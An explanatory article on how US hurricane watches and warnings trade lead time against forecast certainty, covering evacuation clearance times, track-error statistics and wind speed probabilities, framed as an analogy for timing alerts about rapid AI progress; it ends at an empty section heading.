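# Hurricane watches and warnings, the tradeoff between lead time and certainty, and the timing of AI takeoff alerts

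## What a hurricane watch and a hurricane warning say

A hurricane watch means that hurricane conditions, which are sustained winds of at least 74 mph, are possible in an area. A hurricane warning means that forecasters expect those conditions somewhere in the area. In the United States, forecasters issue a watch 48 hours and a warning 36 hours before they expect winds strong enough to make outdoor preparation difficult. An earlier alert gives people more time to board up windows and leave, but the forecast is less certain, so the alert has to cover more coast that the storm will miss.

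Anyone who tried to issue alerts for an AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, would face the same conflict. Governments and companies would want notice before the speed-up is well under way, because laws, security measures and safety tests take time to put in place. The evidence at that stage would be thin and ambiguous. Waiting would improve it, but as AI progress accelerated, more of it would happen during each month of waiting. Hurricane forecasters have repeatedly faced a version of this problem and have written down their rules for handling it.

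### Who issues the alerts

A hurricane is a strong tropical cyclone, a storm that draws energy from warm water and has organized thunderstorms and winds circling a well-defined center. The National Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Names and Definitions* (2025) classifies these storms by maximum sustained wind, the highest one-minute average at a height of ten meters. A storm is a tropical depression up to 38 mph, a tropical storm from 39 to 73 mph, and a hurricane at 74 mph or more. Hurricanes fall into five categories, and damage rises about fourfold with each category.

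The National Hurricane Center in Miami, part of the National Weather Service, decides on wind alerts for the coasts of the mainland United States, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Forecast Center Products* (2024) assigns Hawaii to a sister center, and the Northern Mariana Islands and parts of Micronesia to the forecast office in Guam. Inland, local Weather Service offices decide, using the Hurricane Center's forecast and the same lead times of 48 and 36 hours. The Weather Service's *Weather Forecast Office Tropical Cyclone Products* (2023) requires their alerts to be consistent with those of the center and neighboring offices. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, local offices and the center decide together on alerts for storm surge, the rise of the sea that a storm drives ashore. Hawaii had no such surge alerts until 2026, when the National Hurricane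 Center extended them to the main islands.

Other countries' governments issue their own alerts, often based on the same forecasts. As Hurricane Milton approached Florida in October 2024, the Bahamas issued a tropical storm watch for its northwestern islands, and the National Hurricane Center included that watch in its advisory.

The National Hurricane Center normally issues advisories on Atlantic storms every six hours, at 5 a.m., 11 a.m., 5 p.m. and 11 p.m. Eastern Daylight Time, according to its *NHC Tropical Cyclone Text Product Descriptions*. Each cycle includes a new forecast of the storm's track, intensity and size, at steps from 12 to 120 hours ahead. While a coastal alert is in force, the center adds intermediate advisories so that updates come every three hours, and forecasters can issue a special advisory at any time if the storm changes significantly. A forecaster who is unsure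 at 5 a.m. whether to issue an alert can wait for new data at 11, but people on the coast would then have six fewer hours to prepare.

### The definitions

The United States has watches and warnings for three hazards. The table follows the Weather Service's current definitions.

| Alert | Hazard | Confidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical storm watch | Sustained winds of 39 to 73 mph | Possible | Within 48 hours |
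| Tropical storm warning | Sustained winds of 39 to 73 mph | Expected somewhere in the area | Within 36 hours |
| Hurricane watch | Sustained winds of 74 mph or more | Possible | 48 hours before the forecast onset of tropical-storm-force winds |
| Hurricane warning | Sustained winds of 74 mph or more | Expected somewhere in the area | 36 hours before the forecast onset of tropical-storm-force winds |
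| Storm surge watch | Life-threatening flooding by water moving inland from the shore | Possible somewhere in the area | Generally within 48 hours |
| Storm surge warning | Life-threatening flooding by water moving inland from the shore | A danger somewhere in the area | Generally within 36 hours |

A watch and a warning for the same hazard differ in confidence and in lead time, the time between an alert and the arrival of the conditions it describes. Both lead times were 12 hours shorter before 2010, according to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Issuance Criteria Changes for Tropical Cyclone Watches/Warnings*. The definitions give no percentage for "possible" or "expected", but the center separately publishes the probability of damaging winds for individual towns.

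A hurricane warning means that hurricane conditions are expected somewhere in the warned area, not necessarily everywhere in it. During Milton, the warning on Florida's west coast ran from Bonita Beach, in the southwest, to the mouth of the Suwannee River, far to the north. *Hurricane Milton* (Beven, Alaka and Fritz, 2025), the official account of the storm, places hurricane conditions on a much shorter stretch, from Clearwater Beach and Tampa down to near Venice. The warning was correct, even though many of the people under it saw only tropical storm conditions.

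### Why the clock stops at tropical-storm-force winds

The Weather Service issues hurricane alerts for winds of 74 mph, but it counts the lead time to the arrival of 39 mph winds. That is tropical storm force, when preparation becomes difficult. Work such as boarding up windows should be finished by then, even if the worst of the storm is half a day away.

For example, suppose a hurricane is heading straight for a town at a steady 10 mph. Tropical-storm-force winds reach 150 miles from its center, and hurricane-force winds reach 40 miles.

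| Time | Event | Hours until the center arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | Hurricane watch | 63 |
| Wednesday, 5 a.m. | Hurricane warning | 51 |
| Thursday, 5 p.m. | Tropical-storm-force winds begin | 15 |
| Friday, 4 a.m. | Hurricane-force winds begin | 4 |
| Friday, 8 a.m. | The center comes ashore | 0 |

Under the actual rule, the 36 hours run to the first dangerous winds, so the town has 36 hours of workable weather after the warning. If they ran to the start of hurricane-force winds, the warning would come at 4 p.m. on Wednesday and leave 25 hours of workable weather. If they ran to landfall, it would leave 21 hours, and that figure would change with the storm's speed. A storm of the same size moving twice as fast would leave 28 and a half hours. As long as the forecast holds, counting to the first dangerous winds gives every town the same working time whatever the storm's size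 and speed. If the storm sped up to 15 mph just after the warning, the 36 hours would shrink to 24.

ODM's *Meaning of Watches and Warnings*, a page from Dominica's national disaster office, gives the same 48 and 36 hours, but there the hours are counted back from the arrival of hurricane conditions themselves. In the imaginary town, that would leave 11 fewer hours to prepare.

Forecasters may issue surge alerts earlier than the usual 48 or 36 hours ahead when something else, such as the onset of tropical-storm-force winds, will shorten the time for evacuation. This follows the reasoning behind American hurricane alerts. Surge alerts may also include places that will stay dry but could be cut off by flooding nearby. The extreme wind warning has a much shorter lead time, because it covers sustained winds of at least 115 mph due within an hour. That is too late to evacuate, so the only thing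 left to do is move to an interior room.

### What people should do under each alert

The National Ocean Service's *What is the difference between a hurricane watch and a warning?* advises people under a watch to prepare their homes, review their evacuation plans and listen to local officials. Under a warning, they should complete their preparations and leave immediately if officials direct them to. The National Weather Service's *Hurricane and Tropical Storm Watches, Warnings, Advisories and Outlooks* is a little unclear about when preparations should be finished. It says that the warning comes early enough for people to finish preparing, then that all preparations should be complete. The safest reading is that people should start preparing under the watch and treat the warning as a final prompt to finish.

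Local officials, not the Hurricane Center, order evacuations. Households under a warning should leave immediately if told to, so officials need to decide whether to order an evacuation by about the time the warning is issued, and for a large evacuation that may be too late. Emergency managers from two southeastern states told federal auditors that watches and warnings generally do not give them enough notice for evacuation decisions, so they rely instead on longer-range forecasts and advice from local forecast offices, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *NOAA Should Assess Opportunities to Improve Hurricane Forecasts and Warnings* (2025). The formal alerts therefore mainly guide when households and businesses act, while officials whose decisions need the most lead time have to start from weaker evidence.

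Under the Weather Service's rules, forecasters should issue a watch before a warning whenever possible. They then either replace the watch with a warning or keep it in effect until the threat has passed. A stretch of coast can be under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning when forecasters expect tropical-storm winds but cannot rule out hurricane-force winds. Forecasters may downgrade a hurricane warning before the storm is over only if they are highly certain that they will not have to reissue it. This rule spares people from seeing a warning repeatedly lifted and reissued, but it also keeps some places under warning for a while after their forecast has begun to improve.

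Forecasters can issue a hurricane alert before the storm is a hurricane, because the alert concerns the winds that may reach the coast later. They can also issue one for a potential tropical cyclone, a disturbance that has not yet become a tropical cyclone. On October 7, 2026, *Florida Panhandle Now Under An Official Hurricane Watch* (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, 2026) reported the watch for a storm named Isaias. Isaias reached hurricane strength late that day (CBS News, *Isaias becomes first hurricane of 2026 Atlantic season, threatens northern Gulf Coast*, 2026) and came ashore on the northern Gulf Coast as a Category 2 storm (CBS News, *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall on Gulf Coast as Category 2 storm*, 2026).

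### Track, intensity and size

Whether a town gets hurricane-force winds depends on where the storm goes, how strong it is when it arrives, and how far its winds extend, so an error in any one of these can make the forecast for the town wrong.

A storm's track is the path of its center, and track error is the distance between the center's forecast and actual positions at a given time. The imaginary town's two alerts come roughly 60 and 48 hours before the center arrives. In the National Hurricane Center's figures for the Atlantic from 2021 to 2025, two-thirds of track errors were within 89 miles for forecasts 60 hours ahead and within 71 miles for forecasts 48 hours ahead. Waiting the 12 hours between alerts therefore reduces this margin of error by about 18 miles.

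A small shift in a hurricane's track can greatly change the surge. Milton came ashore at Siesta Key, just south of Tampa Bay. Beven and colleagues report six to nine feet of flooding above ground level from Venice to Boca Grande, south of the landfall, and one to two feet in Tampa Bay, where the wind blew mostly offshore. Both areas were under a surge warning. A landfall a few dozen miles farther north, well within the usual error of a two-day forecast, would have reversed the wind in the bay.

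Intensity is the storm's maximum sustained wind, which may occur in only a small part of it. Size is how far winds of a given strength extend, and one can increase while the other decreases. At its peak over the Gulf, Milton had winds of about 178 mph, but its hurricane-force winds stayed close to the eye. Two days later it had weakened to about 115 mph and grown much larger. A forecast of intensity alone would have made the storm seem less dangerous, even though its winds were reaching a larger area.

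### False alarms, misses and calibration

An alert is a false alarm if the event doesn't happen, and a miss is an event that forecasters gave no timely alert for. The hurricane warning on Mexico's Yucatán coast during Milton, from Celestún to Río Lagartos, was a false alarm. The storm's center passed about 40 to 58 miles to the north, and the hurricane-force winds stayed at sea. The strongest sustained wind reported on the northern peninsula was about 47 mph. Still, it is hard to call the warning a mistake, given how close the storm came and how large ordinary track errors are.

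The Hurricane Center did not forecast the development of Tropical Storm Imelda, which formed off Texas in September 2019. It issued its only tropical storm warning 18 minutes before the first report of tropical storm conditions on the coast. Flooding caused all of the deaths, and local offices had issued flood alerts before landfall, so residents had some notice of the main danger. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General points out that the center's three forecasts for Imelda still scored better than its five-year average. The center's official statistics measured errors in forecasts of storms that already existed and included no performance figures for watches and warnings.

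False alarms are hard to count for watches, because a watch means only that hurricane conditions are possible, which can be true even if none occur. One can instead test calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasters give many towns a 10% chance of hurricane-force winds, about one in ten of those towns should get them. But calibration doesn't determine how high the probability should be before forecasters issue an alert. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who alerted only towns with a 10% chance would raise about nine false alarms for every hit.

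## Choosing how far ahead to alert

An alerting body can set its lead time by working out how long a protective response takes from decision to completion (the action time) and counting back that many hours from the onset of dangerous conditions. It then has to judge whether a forecast made that far ahead is good enough to act on. If it isn't, people must either act on a weak forecast or find a faster way to protect themselves.

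Lead time for an evacuation is counted back from the arrival of tropical-storm-force winds. According to The Atlantic's *We’re Hitting the Limits of Hurricane Preparedness* (2021), an official evacuation has to be nearly complete by then because drivers need to get off the roads and local services shut down.

### How long an evacuation takes

Emergency managers call the action time of an evacuation its clearance time. The *Evacuation Study Summary Document* from Florida's Statewide Regional Evacuation Study Program defines this as the time from the evacuation order until the last vehicle reaches safety or leaves the area. It includes the time people need to secure their homes and get ready, the drive, and congestion delays. A county's clearance time can account for evacuees passing through from neighboring counties, so an order in one of those counties can lengthen it. The state's worst-case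 scenarios assume that everyone in the evacuation zones leaves, with departures spread over 12 hours.

Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, would need about 24 hours to evacuate ahead of a Category 3 hurricane, according to Hillsborough TPO's *Storm Evacuation Forecast & Shelter-in-Place Scenarios Study* (2022), a report for the county's transportation planners. More than half a million people, a third of the county, live in the area at risk. Hurricane warnings now have a lead time of 36 hours, so officials could spend 12 hours deciding after the warning and still finish the evacuation in time. The planners were concerned that officials would have no time to decide, because they assumed a 24-hour lead time that was 12 years out of date. Evacuations for weaker storms take less time. Johnson (2013), in *Regional Hurricane Evacuation Gandy Corridor*, estimated that evacuating along a route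 across Tampa Bay would take about 16 hours at the lowest evacuation level and 22.5 hours at the next.

New Orleans needs far more notice. Its plan for a full evacuation assumes at least 72 hours, according to WWNO's *Evacuating New Orleans* (2022). Buses, trains and planes would carry the 35,000 to 40,000 people who cannot leave on their own, about a tenth of the city's residents. They should all be out 30 hours before tropical-storm-force winds reach the coast, ideally before Louisiana turns every lane of its main evacuation routes outbound for people driving themselves. For the state to do that, several conditions have to hold at least 72 hours before landfall, KFF Health News reported.

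The city had less time than that before Hurricane Ida in 2021. The Atlantic counted 74 hours from the formation of the tropical depression to its landfall as a Category 4 hurricane. In the city's planning timeline, tropical-storm-force winds reach the coast about 12 hours before landfall, so even an evacuation order given as soon as the depression formed would have left only about 62 hours. Mayor LaToya Cantrell ordered only people outside the levees to leave. The city has since added a plan for about 48 hours' notice, in which it would move the people at highest risk first. It has another for storms like Ida, in which it would move nobody until the storm had passed.

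The table compares these action times with the national lead times of 48 hours for a watch and 36 for a warning.

| Response | Action time | If officials act at the watch | If officials act at the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsborough County, Category 3 | 24 hours | 24 hours to spare | 12 hours to spare |
| New Orleans, highest-risk residents first | About 48 hours | Just enough | 12 hours short |
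| New Orleans, full evacuation | 72 hours | 24 hours short | 36 hours short |

A single national lead time probably would not suit both New Orleans and Tampa. One long enough for New Orleans would mean alerting Tampa two days before its officials had to act, when the forecast could still change a great deal.

### How much accuracy a longer range costs

Each year the National Hurricane Center publishes the distances that covered two-thirds of its track errors over the previous five seasons. These distances set the width of the forecast cone, which shows a storm's probable path on a map. The table gives the Atlantic figures for 2026.

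The last two columns are a simplified example in which the imaginary town's hurricane hits a straight coast head-on. Its hurricane-force winds reach 40 miles on either side of the center, so about 80 miles of coast will get them. To allow for an error as large as the published distance, forecasters have to add that distance at each end.

| Hours ahead | Two-thirds of errors within (nautical miles) | In miles | Coast to cover (miles) | Share that gets hurricane-force winds |
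|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39 | 45 | 170 | 47% |
| 36 | 49 | 56 | 190 | 42% |
| 48 | 62 | 71 | 220 | 36% |
| 72 | 95 | 109 | 300 | 27% |
| 96 | 134 | 154 | 390 | 21% |
| 120 | 200 | 230 | 540 | 15% |

Beyond the first day, each extra hour of lead time adds more forecast error than the one before. Extending a forecast from 36 to 48 hours adds 13 nautical miles of error, while extending it from 96 to 120 hours adds 66, or 33 for each 12 hours. At five days, forecasters would have to alert a stretch of coast nearly seven times as long as the part that will get hurricane-force winds.

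The illustration probably overstates the width a little, because some track error comes from storms that follow the expected path but arrive early or late. But it follows the way forecasters work. *From Uncertainty to Warnings* (Berg, 2026), a presentation by the Hurricane Center's warning coordination meteorologist, starts with the strip of coast where forecasters expect hurricane-force winds and adds about 40 nautical miles on each side, roughly the average track error at 36 hours. Forecasters also have to allow for errors in the forecast of the storm's size. At 48 hours, forecasts of how far tropical-storm-force winds extend are off by 20 to 25 nautical miles.

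The storm's angle of approach also matters. If a storm is moving parallel to the shore, a small deviation from the forecast track can determine whether a long stretch of coast gets hurricane-force winds or avoids them entirely. Berg notes that a track like this can put more coast under a warning than a head-on approach would, and that possibly nobody in the warned area will get the winds. Even if nobody does, the risk was real when forecasters issued the warning.

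Another drawback of issuing the watch a day earlier is that it would cover more coast. The table doesn't show this because it counts hours until the storm's center arrives. The imaginary town got its watch 48 hours before tropical-storm-force winds, which was 63 hours before the center. A watch issued 72 hours before those winds would come 87 hours before the center. Interpolating between the published figures gives a two-thirds distance of about 82 nautical miles at 63 hours and 119 at 87, so the earlier watch would cover about 355 miles of coast instead of about 270.

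### From 24 hours to 36

According to Brown and Brennan of the Hurricane Center, the lead times used before 2010 were set in 1987, at 36 hours for a watch and 24 for a warning.

Nine years before the change, *Accuracy of United States Tropical Cyclone Landfall Forecasts in the Atlantic Basin* (Powell and Aberson, 2001) examined whether warnings could go out earlier. It compared the predicted time and place of landfall with the actual ones for 695 forecasts from 1976 to 2000 that had correctly predicted a landfall, nearly always on a US coast. The timing column below gives the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their spread.

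| Hours before predicted landfall | Spread of timing errors (hours) | Average position error (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 | 10.9 | 76 |
| 31 to 42 | 11.1 | 102 |
| 43 to 54 | 14.7 | 124 |
| 55 to 72 | 14.5 | 137 |

Forecasts made about 36 hours ahead predicted timing almost as well as those made 24 hours ahead. Powell and Aberson concluded that warnings could go out about 12 hours earlier without losing much timing accuracy, though they would need to cover more coast because the position error was about a third larger.

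The steady spread in timing is a strong argument for the earlier warning. If a storm arrives 11 hours sooner than forecast, a warning issued 24 hours before the predicted landfall gives 13 hours' notice, while one issued 36 hours before gives 25. Within 30 hours of landfall, forecasters already erred on the safe side, predicting that storms would arrive about two hours earlier than they did. Powell and Aberson attribute this to caution about storms that speed up.

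Powell and Aberson also showed how to turn position errors into a length of coast, using a method from earlier work. The method starts with the width of a typical strip of damage, about 87 miles, and adds as much as two standard deviations of the position error on each side. For a warning 24 hours ahead, this gives about 385 miles of coast, with a 5% chance that damaging winds will fall outside it. Applying the method to their errors for 31 to 42 hours gives about 475 miles.

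Real hurricane warnings were already about that long, covering an average of 400 to 470 miles of coast from 1967 to 1997. Jarrell and DeMaria found in *An Examination of Strategies to Reduce the Size of Hurricane Warning Areas* that the warned area gradually grew over those three decades, even though track forecasts improved considerably.

Powell and Aberson's results may explain part of this. Atlantic track forecasts had improved by 1 to 2% a year, but forecasts of where a storm would come ashore showed no significant improvement between 1976 and 2000. They suspected that a cautious warning policy was one reason. At the time, the Weather Service planned to lengthen the average lead time of its hurricane warnings from 19 hours in 1998 to more than 24 hours, without increasing the length of coast warned. Powell and Aberson doubted that it could do both. They suggested warning earlier and then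 trimming the warned area as the storm approached.

In 2010, the National Hurricane Center began issuing watches and warnings 12 hours earlier, citing growing coastal populations that needed more time to prepare and average track errors that had halved in 15 years. The National Weather Service's *Change to Issuance Criteria for Tropical Cyclone Watches and Warnings* (2010) set the change to take effect on May 15 for the eastern Pacific and June 1 for the Atlantic.

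Hurricane warnings may have gained more than the official 12 hours. Jarrell and DeMaria describe the old warning as due 24 hours before hurricane conditions arrived, while the new one is timed from the arrival of tropical-storm-force winds. Taken literally, the old rule would have brought the imaginary town's warning at 4 a.m. on Thursday, leaving 13 hours of workable weather instead of the 36 under the new rule. Forecasters could have warned earlier than the old rule required, but the 19-hour average suggests they usually didn't.

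Even so, some officials who order evacuations expected little to change. Clayton Scott, the chief hurricane planner for the Savannah area, said that watches and warnings were "great for public perception" but "not terribly important for decision-making" among emergency managers, who were already following the storm. Forecasters at the center also thought the change was unlikely to affect evacuation orders, according to Claims Journal's *Hurricane Forecasters Promise Earlier Warnings* (2010).

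### The case for a 72-hour watch

Forecasts have kept improving since then, but the lead times have not changed. Between 2000 and 2023, the center's average track error for 72-hour Atlantic forecasts fell by 64%. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reported that 72-hour forecasts had become as accurate as 48-hour forecasts were in 2010. If that accuracy was good enough for a watch in 2010, the center could now issue watches a day earlier.

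Officials at the center told the auditors that they had discussed longer lead times for watches but had no formal plans. They said it wasn't clear that users wanted the change, and that the added uncertainty could make the alerts less useful for decisions. The two state emergency agencies had told the auditors otherwise, and were relying on the five-day forecast cone and a 72-hour map of storm surge flooding rather than on watches and warnings. The auditors argued that these alerts may not be serving their purpose if emergency managers make their most important decisions with other products.

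Two agencies are weak evidence of demand, but the center itself seems to accept that evacuations need about 72 hours. Slides from NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, include a proposal to extend storm surge guidance to 72 hours before landfall because that was a "more actionable time period for many evacuation decisions". So the disagreement is mostly about whether to issue the public alert earlier too, now that officials have other forecasts for the longer range.

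The National Hurricane Center can use a better forecast to alert people earlier or to alert fewer people unnecessarily, but it can't use the same improvement fully for both. A 72-hour watch today would be about as accurate as a 48-hour watch was in 2010, so moving to 72 hours would give up most of the precision that watches have gained since. A household that needs a day to board up its windows and pack would benefit little from the earlier alert. New Orleans would benefit more, because its officials currently have to order a full evacuation a day before any watch is issued, and a formal alert might make that order easier to justify to residents.

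NOAA accepted the auditors' recommendation to assess whether the alerts give enough notice. It said the Weather Service planned to discuss longer lead times with users and was working toward track forecasts seven days ahead. The center can now also begin advisories on some threatening disturbances 72 hours ahead, before any watch is due.

In April 2026, Berg told the National Hurricane Conference that the center was investigating "increased and/or dynamic lead times". A dynamic lead time would presumably vary with the storm or the place, which could give New Orleans its 72 hours without alerting Tampa as early. But people would then have to read the details of a watch to know how much time it gives them. Forecasters already use some discretion, and Berg says they consider factors such as the time of day, the day of the week, holidays and how vulnerable the area is.

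The standard lead times did not change in the 2026 hurricane season. On October 8, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Public Advisory* (2026) still gave 36 hours as the typical lead time of a hurricane warning. The warning for Isaias ran from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the line between Bay and Gulf counties in Florida. That is roughly 200 miles, about half the average length in the period Jarrell and DeMaria studied, although one storm is weak evidence of a trend.

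### Acting faster instead of alerting earlier

An alerting body can also reduce the time a response takes, so that officials can wait for a better forecast before starting it.

Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, used the Hurricane Center's forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to estimate how much shorter evacuation lead times reduce false alarms. Officials typically have to decide on an evacuation 48 to 72 hours ahead. In some regions, every six hours cut from that lead time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. If each six-hour cut removed a tenth of the remaining false alarms, shortening the lead time by a day would remove about a third of them. This is a rough extrapolation, and the benefit will differ from one coast to another.

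Adding road space did not reduce clearance times in Hillsborough County's evacuation simulations. Hillsborough TPO modeled small, cheap lane additions at the worst bottlenecks, and then the use of interstate shoulders as extra lanes. The shoulder result surprised the planners. The modelers explained that the simulation favors interstates because evacuees tend to travel long distances, so drivers left local roads for the extra lanes and filled them.

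In the planners' model, clearance times fell when departures took six hours after the order instead of 12. Getting half a million people to leave twice as quickly would be much harder in practice, but the result suggests that a clear alert that people act on promptly can partly substitute for an earlier one. It also suggests that officials should measure how long people take to leave, as well as how long the roads take to empty.

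New Orleans shortened its action time in another way, by moving only the people at highest risk before the storm, such as those who need dialysis or electrically powered medical equipment. The city needs about 48 hours to do this. Alessandra Jerolleman, a disaster researcher at Tulane University, asked what would happen to everyone else who turned up at the pickup sites. The city's emergency director, Collin Arnold, told WWNO that they would go to a refuge in the city, where they would have to sit out the storm. The plan therefore gives the city an extra day of forecasting but gives most people less protection.

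### What AI forecasts add

Until recently, it seemed that better track forecasts might not add much more lead time. Experts at the Hurricane Center had written that these forecasts might be approaching a limit of predictability, and the auditors found that the forecasts were improving more slowly.

AI weather models have changed that outlook. They learn from past weather how a storm is likely to develop, instead of calculating it from physics equations. According to NOAA slides, the center's forecasters had Google DeepMind's model and other AI models available in 2025 and planned to combine AI and conventional forecasts in 2026. *Nature* published the DeepMind model in August 2026. In a comparison by its developers, the model could forecast a storm's track as accurately as a leading conventional model, but a day or more further ahead.

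Over the 2025 season, the model's track forecasts were also more accurate on average than the center's official ones. If official five-day forecasts became as accurate as four-day forecasts are now, the two-thirds distance at five days would drop from 200 nautical miles to 134. One season is a small sample, though, and the model's advantage may vary from year to year.

Little of this gain appears in the published distances so far. The 2026 distances are based on forecast errors from 2021 to 2025, and forecasters had the DeepMind model for only the last of those seasons. If its advantage holds, the distances should shrink over the next few years, and the argument for a 72-hour watch will get stronger. Officials in New Orleans could benefit sooner, since they already use longer-range forecasts to make decisions.

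But a better track forecast helps only once a storm has formed. Ida came ashore 74 hours after it formed, and its winds arrived before that, so even a perfect track forecast from then on could not have given New Orleans the 72 hours it needed before the winds.

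## Choosing how likely the event must be

After choosing a lead time, an alerting body must decide how likely dangerous conditions have to be before it issues an alert. The definitions of hurricane watches and warnings express this likelihood only as "possible" and "expected", respectively. In practice, a town under a hurricane watch has had a 10 to 20% chance of hurricane-force winds, and a town under a hurricane warning 25 to 30%. The figure for warnings is lower than "expected" suggests because the word applies to the warned area as a whole, and hurricane conditions have reached some part of it about three times in four.

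### The record of watches and warnings

Brennan (2012), in *Wind Speed and Intensity Probabilities*, gives the US averages for 2000 to 2008.

| | Hurricane watch | Hurricane warning |
|---|---|---|
| Coast under the alert | 477 miles | 403 miles |
| Coast that got hurricane-force winds | 89 miles | 99 miles |
| Chance at any one point under the alert | 19% | 25% |

The percentages are the second row divided by the first. About four in five places under a watch, and three in four under a warning, did not get hurricane-force winds. These winds were only six percentage points more likely in places under a warning ("expected") than in places under a watch ("possible").

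Hurricane conditions can be "expected" on a coast even when each town there has only a 25% chance of them. For example, forecasters might be certain that a hurricane will bring hurricane-force winds to 100 miles of a 400-mile coast, but have no idea which 100 miles.

Real warnings are less certain than that. James Franklin and Mark DeMaria checked 943 advisories from 1987 to 2018 that had a hurricane warning in effect. Hurricane conditions occurred somewhere in the warned area after all but 258 of them, or 73% of the time, according to Berg's 2024 talk *Defining the Warning*. For warnings of at least tropical storm conditions, the figure was 87%. A storm that keeps a coast under warning for two days counts about eight times in these totals, so there are far fewer independent cases than advisories.

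Franklin and DeMaria also found that hurricane-force winds reach, on average, about 10% of the coast under a hurricane watch and 30% of the coast under a hurricane warning. The watch figure is about half of Brennan's. The longer lead times since 2010 may explain some of the difference, because an earlier watch has to cover more coast. The two figures may also have been calculated differently.

About two and a half days before Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana in 2005, every point on the northern Gulf Coast had less than a 25% chance of hurricane-force winds. Yet it was nearly certain that some part of that coast would get them, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities Products* (2014). Southeastern Louisiana and the western Florida Panhandle had about the same chance, but only Louisiana got those winds.

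Hurricane Charley in 2004 shows the risk of reading the forecast track too literally. On the afternoon before landfall, the official track ran over Tampa, but the chance of hurricane-force winds was about 30% along much of Florida's west coast, including Port Charlotte, where Charley came ashore.

### How the center computes the chance at one place

The Hurricane Center first published probabilities in 1983, for Hurricane Alicia. These "strike probabilities" gave the chance that a storm's center would pass within 50 nautical miles of a place on one side, or 75 on the other, up to three days ahead. They accounted only for errors in the forecast track, so a place could have a high strike probability even if the storm was too small or weak to do much harm there.

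In 2006 the center replaced them with wind speed probabilities. These give the chance that sustained winds of at least 39, 58 or 74 mph will reach a particular place within five days. DeMaria, Knaff and colleagues, in *Improvements to the Operational Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probability Model*, describe the method, which simulates 1,000 versions of the storm:

1. The program starts from the center's official forecast of track and intensity.
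2. It draws track errors at random from the center's forecasts of the previous five years and shifts the forecast positions by those amounts. It keeps successive errors consistent, so a simulated storm that is well to the left of the official track after one day will usually still be to the left after two.
3. It alters the intensity in the same way, and adjusts it if the new track crosses land that the official track avoids, or the reverse.
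4. It gives the storm a size, using the storm's present size, the usual size of similar storms, and past errors in such estimates.
5. Once it has 1,000 storms, it counts how many bring the wind in question to a given place.

In an example from Daniel Brown of the Hurricane Center, 370 of the 1,000 storms bring tropical-storm-force winds to Nantucket, so the island has a 37% chance of those winds.

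Since 2010, the program has also accounted for how much the weather models disagree. It uses that disagreement and a few other signs to predict how large a forecast's track error will be. It sorts past errors into three groups by their predicted size, then draws from the group that matches the current storm. When the models agree closely, the simulated storms stay closer together. Applied to one forecast of Hurricane Gustav in 2008, this method raised the chance of 58 mph winds by up to about 10 percentage points near the official track and lowered it by up to about 7 farther away.

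A count of 1,000 simulated storms includes some random noise. If the true chance is 10%, another run of the program would typically differ by about a percentage point, so an official shouldn't read much into a change from 10% to 11%. The map can be further off, because the program calculates chances at points about 50 kilometers apart and fills in the values between them. In *Advanced Applications of the Monte Carlo Wind Probability Model*, DeMaria and Kidder (2011) tested two hurricanes and found that this usually made a difference of 1.5 to 4 percentage points near the landfall, but as much as 25 at a few places.

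The probabilities have been fairly well calibrated. Santos, DeMaria and colleagues, in *The Determination of Optimal Thresholds of Tropical Cyclone Incremental Wind Speed Probabilities*, checked 401 forecasts from 2004 to 2008 at 343 points on the US coast. Tropical-storm-force winds occurred about as often as forecast, and hurricane-force winds somewhat more often, perhaps because those years had an unusual number of very large storms. DeMaria and colleagues found the opposite error for the whole Atlantic from 2008 to 2011, when the forecast chances of hurricane-force winds were a little too high. Errors that change direction from one sample to the next are less worrying than a steady bias, which would make any fixed threshold too strict or too lax.

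The same simulations show when winds might arrive, which matters because an alert's lead time ends when tropical-storm-force winds first arrive. In one forecast for Katrina, the most likely of the listed periods for those winds to begin in New Orleans was the 24 hours from 1 a.m. on Monday, August 29, with a 34% chance. But the earlier periods had a combined chance of 38%. Brennan reports that the winds did begin before 1 a.m., at least three hours earlier than the official forecast implied, so an official who planned around the most likely period would have started too late.

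### The chance at the edge of an alert

Forecasters drew the old watches and warnings without using a set probability, but researchers can look up the probability at the edges of the areas they chose. Mainelli, Knabb and colleagues did this in *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities and Their Relationships with Coastal Watches* for the fifteen storms from 2004 to 2006 that led to a hurricane watch or warning on the mainland US coast. The table gives the average five-day chance of hurricane-force winds when forecasters first issued each alert.

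| Points on the coast | Watch | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| At the ends of the alert area | 10% | 11% |
| Everywhere in the alert area | 14% | 17% |
| Where hurricane-force winds later occurred | 23% | 32% |

When a watch began, even the places that later got hurricane-force winds had, on average, only a 23% chance of getting them. That average stayed below 45% in every storm, for both watches and warnings. An agency that waited until hurricane-force winds were more likely than not in a given town would have alerted almost nobody in time.

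Forecasters usually add the average track error to each side of the strip where they expect hurricane-force winds, which should produce roughly the 10% chance at the edges. If track errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the storm has about a 10% chance of straying far enough to one side to bring hurricane-force winds to that end of the warned area. This holds whether the average error is 40 nautical miles or 100, as long as the strip is fairly wide. A better track forecast therefore shortens the warned coast but leaves the chance at its ends about the same. The calculation ignores errors in the storm's forecast intensity and size, so the close match with Mainelli and colleagues' figure is partly luck.

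Mainelli and colleagues proposed turning this habit into a rule. Forecasters would start with every point where the chance of hurricane-force winds was at least 10%. A point already under an alert would stay under it until that chance fell below 1%. A new alert would also have to span at least a few breakpoints, the fixed places on the coast where alerts can begin and end. The rule would give forecasters a first guess, and they would still make the decision.

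The rule would use the chance over the next 48 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a watch. The official lead times were then 24 and 36 hours, but from 2000 to 2006 forecasters issued warnings about 34 hours ahead and watches about 50 hours ahead on average, because they often counted back from the arrival of tropical-storm-force winds. The 2010 change therefore probably gave people less extra time than the written rules suggest.

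### Hurricane Earl at Cape Hatteras

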